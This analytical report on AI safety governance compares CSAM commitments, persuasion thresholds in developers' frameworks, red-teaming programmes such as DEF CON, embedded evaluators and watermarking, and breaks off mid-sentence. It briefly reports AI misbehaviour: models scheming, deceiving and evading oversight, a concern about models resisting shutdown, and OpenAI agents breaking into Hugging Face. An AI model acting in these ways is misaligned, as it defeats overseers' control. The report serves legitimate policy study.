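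The voluntary commitments on generative AI are just as mixed. They date from April 2024, when Thorn launched the initiative with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025). The principles cover developing, deploying and maintaining a model. Thorn says it wrote the paper behind them with All Tech Is Human and some of the participating companies, so some developers helped write the commitments they then signed.

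The companies also promised to publish their progress. Portnoff and Simpson's report, which runs to April 2025, covers eleven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Google reported that it found CSAM while preparing training data and sent it to NCMEC. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its own training data. Meta filters its data but exempts some sources, including platforms for which it has evidence of existing CSAM screening. One of its criteria is whether the platform publicly says that it screens for CSAM.

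Thorn did not audit any of this. Companies could answer a survey or link to reports they had already published, and Thorn looked for gaps only where a company agreed. The commitments also don't guarantee useful reporting. NCMEC names twelve companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to locate the offence, and two of them, Amazon's AI division and the image-generation company Invoke, had signed up with Thorn. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

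#### Authorised testing in the UK

A developer who tests whether a model will produce CSAM may commit a crime if it does. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, gives this as the reason for a change in British law. He writes that companies "cannot identify when safeguards fail" without such tests.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government authorise testers and give them a defence against prosecution. The original bill covered only CSAM, but the government widened it in November 2025 to include extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation and charge fees. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until ministers make regulations under it.

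BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child-safety charities could become testers. The Act allows testing but doesn't require it, so its effect will depend on who volunteers. If a company tests its model, the coder can credit the company for the work or Parliament for making it legal. Developers use much the same method to test models for weapons knowledge.

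The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to create CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. This part is not yet in force. The offence is much simpler to classify, since a government wrote it and it targets a present harm. According to the factsheet, it will not criminalise AI developers, only offenders who adapt models to create CSAM.

#### The response to Grok

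The limits of voluntary commitments became obvious around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X were getting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photos of real people into sexualised images. Most of the images were of women, but some were of children. In January, Ofcom and the European Commission began investigating X, California's attorney general began investigating xAI, and X restricted Grok's ability to edit photos of real people.

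xAI is not among the eleven companies in Thorn's progress report. It is also on NCMEC's list of companies with thin reports, although NCMEC credits it, too, with significant improvements in early 2026.

The restriction on Grok is a present-harm safeguard that its developer, xAI, built and operates, so it appears to count against the producer pattern. But xAI released the tool without an adequate restriction and tightened it only when regulators and the public were demanding action. A coder who credits whoever forced the change would classify the safeguard as the work of governments, which would support the pattern. That seems the fairer reading here, but it is hard to apply as a general rule because a coder rarely knows what a company would have done without the pressure.

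### Two lists in the EU Code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats CSAM differently in two of its lists. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers what the Act calls systemic risks.

Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSAM appears instead in Appendix 1.1, which sets out broader types of risk, with examples for developers to consider when deciding what else might be systemic. A developer can therefore conclude that CSAM is not a systemic risk of its model and leave it out of the full assessment required for the four listed risks.

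A reasonable argument for leaving CSAM off the compulsory list is that the AI Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which offenders don't need. According to the UK government's factsheet, offenders adapt off-the-shelf models, sometimes by training the models on pictures of a particular child. But OpenAI's 75,027 reports in six months suggest that many people also try to misuse a leading developer's services.

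A coder who reads only the compulsory list would probably label the chapter a catastrophic-risk safeguard, while one who includes the examples could call it dual-goal. The producer is also hard to code, because the European Commission appointed the chairs who led the drafting, but they describe themselves on artificialintelligenceact.eu as independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking. If the coder credits the Commission and uses the compulsory list, the chapter is a catastrophic-risk safeguard produced by a public body, which counts against the producer pattern.

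## Election misuse and mass persuasion

Candidates, charities and newspapers all try to change people's minds, and most of what they do is legal, so misuse of persuasion is harder to define than child abuse imagery. AI could cause harm by making this work much cheaper, by faking a candidate's voice or, in the worst case, by talking almost anyone into almost anything. OpenAI has treated persuasion both as a potential catastrophic risk and as a matter for its usage policies.

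### OpenAI's four levels

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk. Three were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The fourth was persuasion. OpenAI set the levels for persuasion by asking what quality of human persuasion a model could produce at almost no cost:

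| Level | What the model's persuasion matches | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a chat with an ordinary person | It would help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
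| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and to develop it further only if it scored high or below. In 2024 the company rated both GPT-4o and o1 medium for persuasion, one level below the score that would have blocked their release.

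The persuasion scale in OpenAI's framework runs from present harms, such as scams and biased journalism, to a critical level that would be catastrophic and has no precedent. A coder who labels the whole category would call it a catastrophic-risk safeguard, because OpenAI introduced the framework as one. If coders label each level separately, they would probably put medium under present harm and critical under catastrophic risk. The high level could fit either label, since campaigns already use human persuaders to try to swing national elections.

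### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released that April, doesn't list persuasion as either a tracked category or a "research category". It tracks only three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI created the research categories for risks that need more study, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons there.

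A capability now has to pass five tests before OpenAI will track it. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired them, and three are almost the same as Meta's: the harm must be plausible, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The other two are stricter or more specific:

- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

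Meta's criteria include long-form scams while OpenAI's very similar criteria exclude persuasion, which is a little odd because those scams rely on persuasion. Each company applies its own criteria, so the results partly reflect its judgment about which risks to prioritise.

OpenAI briefly argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria. It doesn't specify which criterion they fail, but it refers to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. That definition covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses, and someone could steal an election without causing much of any of these. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, includes damage to democracy among possible catastrophes. OpenAI gives no evidence that models had turned out to be less persuasive than it feared.

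In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi attributes the removal to a different test, the one for instantaneous or irremediable harm. He objects that persuasion could be impossible to undo because the people affected would no longer want to undo it. A model at the old critical level could even persuade people that it was harmless. This argument is good for the critical level but much weaker for today's political chatbots, because a voter whose views have shifted slightly can still hear from the other side.

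He also complains that OpenAI didn't even make persuasion a research category, which seems the better objection. OpenAI created those categories for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. It had earlier described critical persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states, and it is hard to see why such a weapon couldn't lead to thousands of deaths.

Other critics spoke to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that detects political deepfakes, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, argued that persuasion may be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks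 just as their models came close to posing them.

An anonymous safety researcher defended OpenAI. He thought persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. The second point is strong. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A test of persuasive power would give a high score both to such a chatbot and to one that spreads conspiracy theories.

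### What changed besides the label

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three ways the company will deal with persuasion outside that framework. Its Model Spec sets rules for how its models should behave. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion.

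At least two of these were already in place. The new framework links to a version of the Model Spec and a report on misuse investigations, both from February 2025, two months before the change. OpenAI gave up the assessment before release and the promise to hold back a model that scored too high.

OpenAI lost a safeguard. Usage rules and investigations are useful, and investigators can find real campaigns that no laboratory test would reveal, but these measures mostly work after someone has started to misuse a model. They also cannot show whether OpenAI's next model will be much more persuasive than its last.

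The catastrophic-risk column lost an item, and the present-harm column gained little or nothing. A coder could easily mistake this for one safeguard moving between columns, because the catastrophic-risk label disappeared and OpenAI pointed to present-harm safeguards.

OpenAI still does not track persuasion under this framework. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has the same three tracked categories as in 2025. OpenAI plans a larger revision of the framework, which it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model showed signs of having reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security, and doesn't mention persuasion.

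However, OpenAI now covers persuasion again in a different document. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks.

The newer document describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. This is essentially its position from April 2025, except that it now gives the risk a more serious label. A coder would conclude that OpenAI considers persuasion a catastrophic risk from reading only the newer document, but would conclude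 the opposite from reading only the Preparedness Framework.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU Code

The EU Code is probably the reason for the new label. Its compulsory list includes harmful manipulation but not CSAM. Harmful manipulation might not have made the list. Goldman and Kahn reported that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version came out that July.

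CSET (2025) describes what developers who sign the Code have to do about each of the four risks:

1. Write scenarios that show how the risk could lead to harm in the real world.
2. Test the model with state-of-the-art evaluations, and gather other evidence such as incident reports and expert interviews.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the result with tiers of risk that the developer defined in advance.
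5. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and repeat the process.

The tiers have to be measurable, and developers must set them in advance so that they cannot relax their standards just before a launch. OpenAI's public framework has no such tier for manipulation, which looks like a gap. But the company describes the document as a summary, so the full version that regulators see may include more detail.

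OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some support, but only as an addition to testing. The companies that signed the Code meet regularly with the European Commission's AI Office. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, participants in the July 2026 meeting discussed how information about real-world use could complement pre-release evaluations.

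The Code also has limited reach. Meta refused to sign it, although the AI Act still applies to Meta. Developers who sign can set their own level of acceptable risk and publish summaries only in some cases. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has seriously tested for manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported the change alongside another new concern, that a model might try to stop people from switching it off.

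The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) puts manipulation in the same chapter as weapons and cyberattacks. Google still labels the manipulation threshold exploratory (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*), but it now recommends the same protection against theft for models that cross it as for models that cross the weapons or cyber threshold.

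The same edition introduced a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google defined one for weapons and one for models that can act stealthily, but none for manipulation. Most election misuse so far would presumably fall below the severe level. Google leaves less severe risks to its general AI principles, so a coder who reads only the framework will find what it says about catastrophic manipulation but miss whatever Google does about ordinary election misuse.

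Google also tests for manipulation before release, which OpenAI considers less suitable than monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, including threat models and testing by outsiders. But its chapter on safeguards against misuse only has sections on how well Google's defences work against cyberattacks and weapons, and none on manipulation. For now, the threshold mainly commits Google to measuring the risk.

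It is unclear whether Google or the EU should get credit for Google's threshold. Google had voiced support for the EU Code by July 2025 and added the threshold two months later, so the Code may well have prompted it. Google DeepMind attributes the new edition to work with outside experts and lessons from earlier versions. If the coder credits Google, the threshold is a catastrophic-risk safeguard from a developer and supports the producer pattern, but it counts against the pattern if the coder credits the EU. The choice is easier for OpenAI's newer framework, because OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements.

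### How persuasive the models are

The best experiments so far suggest that chatbots can shift political opinions by a few points, and sometimes more. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

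The chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. American voters had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, which would explain some of the difference.

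In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive through three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The techniques worked largely by getting the model to include more information, and they also made it less accurate.

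Safeguards that depend on testing a model before release can fail because someone could later train a fairly unpersuasive model to be much more persuasive. Such retraining is easiest with open-weight models, whose users are also beyond the reach of OpenAI's usage rules and investigators.

Google DeepMind (2026) has published a method for testing manipulation rather than persuasion in general. Researchers measure each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to one of three groups: a comparison group without AI, one with an explicitly steered chatbot, and one with a chatbot that is not explicitly steered. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe what participants do. The method covers both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model resorts to it). The comparison group is especially useful because it shows how much of the change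 would have happened without AI.

All these experiments probably overstate the effect of a single conversation in real life. Participants had agreed to take part, whereas a voter can close the chat window, and a shift on a rating scale doesn't always change a vote. But models have improved a lot since 2025, and one chatbot can talk to millions of people.

Here, as with fraud, a coder has to decide whether to add up small harms that share a cause. A shift of two or three points in one person is trivial, but the same shift in every user of a popular chatbot could decide a close election. If the coder adds up these harms, mass persuasion by one model could count as a catastrophe.

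### Measures aimed at elections

Most safeguards written for elections deal with fakes, which are easier to define than manipulation. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord covered realistic audio, video and images that misrepresented candidates or officials, or that misled people about how to vote. It did not cover chatbots that argued for a candidate in text.

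The companies made eight commitments, including trying to detect deceptive content, developing ways to mark where content came from, and telling the public what they were doing. The accord had no penalties for companies that did little, which makes it a weak safeguard. But developers and platforms produced it to address a present harm, so it counts against the producer pattern.

OpenAI signed the accord two months after listing effects on elections under catastrophic risk. The accord concerns fake content, while the earlier document concerns the abilities of future models. But a coder who sorts by topic would file both under elections and then have to pick a single label for them.

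#### State laws on deepfakes

American states have done more than the federal government about political deepfakes. By late 2025, 28 states had passed laws on them. Most of these laws require deepfakes to be labeled, while a few ban some deepfakes in the period before an election.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the stricter laws, both from California. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The other restricted the distribution of such content, and he found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

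These laws fit the producer pattern well because governments passed them to address a present harm. But the total depends on whether a coder counts all the laws that legislatures passed or only those still enforceable. A coder who counts all passed laws would include both California laws that the judge struck down.

#### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to tell them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls.

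The Federal Communications Commission responded within weeks by applying an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Act, so callers generally need consent before they use one. This applies to calls selling insurance as well as calls imitating a president.

The ruling applies to honest and dishonest calls alike, because the 1991 law is about unwanted calls rather than deception. A coder could therefore class the ruling as consumer protection, based on the law's purpose, or as election protection, based on the event that prompted it. Either way, it is a present-harm safeguard from a government.

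The commission fined Kramer $6 million under yet another law, for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges that included voter suppression. A coder who searches only for measures that mention AI would find the commission's ruling but miss the caller-ID law behind the fine.

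## Red-teaming programmes

Red-teaming is organised testing in which people, or other AI models, try to make a system behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the problem. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Meta's scam simulations and the UK institute's fraud evaluation are examples, and British law now allows red-teaming for abuse material.

Red-teaming is hard to label because its goal depends on what the testers ask. Using the same software and scoring sheet, they could try to get a chatbot to insult an ethnic group and then ask it for help with a pathogen. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, its Red Teaming Network of outside testers includes researchers and civil society organisations who look for cyber risks, biological and chemical threats, and societal harms. A coder would have to label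 the network dual-goal if it counts as one safeguard, but could usually pick a single label for each test if they are counted separately.

### How a programme works

A programme usually has five stages: setting the scope, recruiting testers, scoring the results, fixing problems and publishing the findings.

The organisers first decide which harms to look for and which version of the system to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave outside cybersecurity and biology testers access to models with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what a model can do, and repeating them with safeguards shows how much of that a user could still get from it.

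The choice of testers affects what they find. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited 20 people from stereotyped groups and gave them up to 45 minutes each to draw out harmful answers. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The participants recognised stereotypes that a virologist might have missed, but most of them presumably couldn't have judged whether laboratory instructions would work.

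Scoring is often the hardest part of red-teaming, especially for social harms. One task at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas was to make a model say that some groups of people were less valuable than others. A participant got a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the judges disagreed about whether this counted.

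After the scoring, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or improve its own tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess how it estimated the worst that someone could do with them. OpenAI changed its method in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so outsiders could trace the fixes more clearly than they usually can.

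The developer usually decides whether findings are published. Contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get its written approval before they publish, which OpenAI says protects confidential information and catches factual errors. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compares six early exercises, five run by the companies whose models were being tested, plus the public exercise at DEF CON. It notes that industry teams don't disclose all their methods.

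### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people red-teamed eight chatbots over two and a half days at DEF CON. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants ranged from security professionals to an 11-year-old who got a model to give him directions to a nonexistent volcano. They chose from 21 tasks, without knowing which company's model they were talking to, and earned points when judges accepted their results.

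The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of their attempts for grading. The judges accepted 2,702 (42%), although the slides give the rate as 45%.

The success rate reveals little about how safe the companies' products were. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). More usefully, the report found that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People who share their opinions with a chatbot may therefore prompt false or biased answers without meaning to.

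The slides give the wording of every task, so it is possible to count them by goal. The coding rule here sorts each task by what success would show: that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, or that it does something that already hurts people. Three kinds of task need rows of their own:

| What the task tests | Tasks | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm, such as stereotypes, surveillance or legal misinformation | 15 | 11,367 (65%) |
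| Plain errors: bad maths, contradictions and invented places | 3 | 3,403 (19%) |
| Any harmful answer at all | 2 | 1,321 (8%) |
| Unauthorised access to a company network | 1 | 1,378 (8%) |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |

The network task is the hardest to classify. The model played a systems administrator at a fictional company, and the participant had to talk it into granting administrator rights. Serious cyberattacks can start this way, but so can many minor ones. A participant could also have asked about weapons in the two tasks that accepted any harmful answer. Even if all three tasks counted as tests of catastrophic risk, they would make up only a seventh of the total.

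The organisers matched each task to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document about problems such as discrimination and privacy. With different tasks, the same people could have tested for catastrophic risks, but it would be unwise to invite thousands of strangers to look for weapons instructions. Public exercises are therefore likely to focus on present harms, whoever organises them.

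Later public exercises support this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot by NIST, the US standards agency, in which 457 people signed up to test three models. It also covers a challenge run by Singapore's media regulator to look for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries.

### Specialists and government institutes

Developers mostly test for weapons risks in private. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had biology experts test their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

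OpenAI doesn't call this red-teaming, because it uses that term only for tests of specific safeguards. Anthropic, whose Frontier Red Team specialises in national-security risks, uses the term more broadly. In 2023 it used "red-teaming" to describe more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model could produce harmful biological information. A coder who searches for "red-teaming" could therefore find Anthropic's work and miss very similar work at OpenAI.

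Governments also test for catastrophic risks. In August 2024, OpenAI signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which is part of NIST. It was already working with the institute's British counterpart (now the AI Security Institute). The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model that year on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch.

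NIST has worked on both catastrophic risk and present harm. One programme tests for dangerous capabilities, and another invites the public to probe everyday chatbots. A coder who gives each agency a single label would miss one of these goals.

#### Counting the tests in a system card

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks when it releases the model. OpenAI summarises the outside tests it arranged for GPT-5 under five headings:

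- working independently on long tasks;
- scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden goals;
- deception and evading oversight;
- planning laboratory work;
- offensive hacking.

Under the rule used for DEF CON, all five concern catastrophic risk. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for the model's July 2026 system card. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the subjects as strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which also concern catastrophic risk because all three involve loss of control.

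The count is therefore zero out of 21 at DEF CON and five out of five for GPT-5's outside tests. These counts exaggerate the difference between the two, so they support the producer pattern less strongly than they seem to. OpenAI says its system cards also cover fairness, bias and other societal risks, and it consults separate panels of doctors and well-being experts about mental health. A coder who counts only outside tests would miss most of this work on present harms.

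### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment was to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team new models. It covered biological and cyber risks, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination, so it served both catastrophic-risk and present-harm goals. It applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and the companies faced no specific penalty for breaking it.

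The White House announced the DEF CON exercise in May. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) writes that his office, the White House science office, helped design the tasks. He says the exercise is consistent with the July promise and useful for finding bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as security flaws. CyberScoop reports that the companies agreed to take part only after the White House became involved.

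The government made part of the promise compulsory that October through an executive order. According to ITPro Today, the order required developers of the most advanced systems to red-team them and report the results to the government before release. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the DEF CON organisers, welcomed the order but argued that public exercises bring in perspectives that professional teams miss. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

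The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation covered much the same issues. The closest federal successor is another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one of the accord's pledges as working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. So far, the resulting programmes have concentrated on catastrophic risks and done little about bias and discrimination, which the 2023 commitments also covered.

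### Outside testers inside the companies

By 2026, some outside testers wanted much more than access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and that testing the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

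#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and have about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

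METR published its first major result three weeks later. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This matters for catastrophic risk because people may struggle to control AI systems that rapidly build better ones.

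METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier pilot with four companies, mentions no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. One plausible explanation for the difference is that deeper access exposes more trade secrets. If so, deeper access gives outsiders better-informed conclusions but makes those conclusions harder to check.

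#### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with four groups:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
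- **Transluce**, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

All four assignments mainly concern alignment and control. Transluce also does research on child safety, but that isn't part of its pilot.

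Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to what Altman promised. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

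NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups and that the field has no standards yet for such work. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. The terms are better than having no outsiders present, but OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors see.

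Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, takes a similar view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praises the choice of groups but considers the programme well short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

#### Who gets the credit

An outside test needs a developer to grant access and someone else to do the testing. Depending on which of them the coder credits, the producer pattern gains or loses support:

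| Programme | Main goal | Who gave access | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Present harm | Eight companies | Members of the public, organised by civil society groups |
| Joint test of o1, 2024 | Catastrophic risk | OpenAI | US and UK government institutes |
| METR's assessment, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Anthropic | A nonprofit |
| Transluce's pilot, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | OpenAI | A nonprofit |

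Only DEF CON fits the pattern if the coder credits whoever did the testing, but the other three fit instead if the coder credits whoever gave access.

The coder could also credit the government that asked for the test. That is reasonable for DEF CON, since the White House had to persuade the companies to take part, but less convincing for the 2026 programmes. Both companies link those programmes to the White House accord, but Anthropic and Altman had promised deep access for outsiders before it, and Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

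Crediting a programme to whoever paid for it is no easier. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its third-party assessors and that some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but used Anthropic's models for free. Donors presumably pay most of the remaining costs at both nonprofits.

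Government funding may complicate this further. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. If governments adopted it, a coder who attributes safeguards to their funder would then list METR's work as a government safeguard, even if the same people kept running the same tests.

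## Provenance marks and watermarks

Provenance marks show that an AI system made or edited a piece of content. They help people find out where a picture, recording or text came from, but they don't stop a model from producing it. Developers mostly mark content by attaching a signed record to the file or by hiding a statistical pattern in the content itself.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, such as the date on a photo. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. When an image generator follows the standard, it takes three steps:

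1. It writes a record of which system made the image and, usually, when.
2. It computes a hash of the image, much like the fingerprints that companies use to find known abuse images, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the developer holds.

Anyone can check the signature against the developer's public certificate. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record after signing. Camera makers use the same standard, so it can also help show that a photo is genuine.

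The record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that it can be stripped or broken by things such as uploads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots. A missing signature is therefore very weak evidence about where a file came from, though a valid one is good evidence. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

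A hidden watermark survives more of these changes than metadata but holds less information, so OpenAI and Google put both on their images. According to Heise's *Finally uniform AI labeling*, a watermark's identifier can sometimes also be used to recover a file's lost metadata.

### A watermark made of word choices

Plain text can't carry metadata, so any mark has to be in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Maryland, describes one of the best-known methods. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous one to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" set and a "red" set, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model then tends to pick a green token when several words would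 do, but the increase is too small to change the choice when only one word fits.

A detector can rebuild the same sets without access to the model and count the green tokens. The test is:

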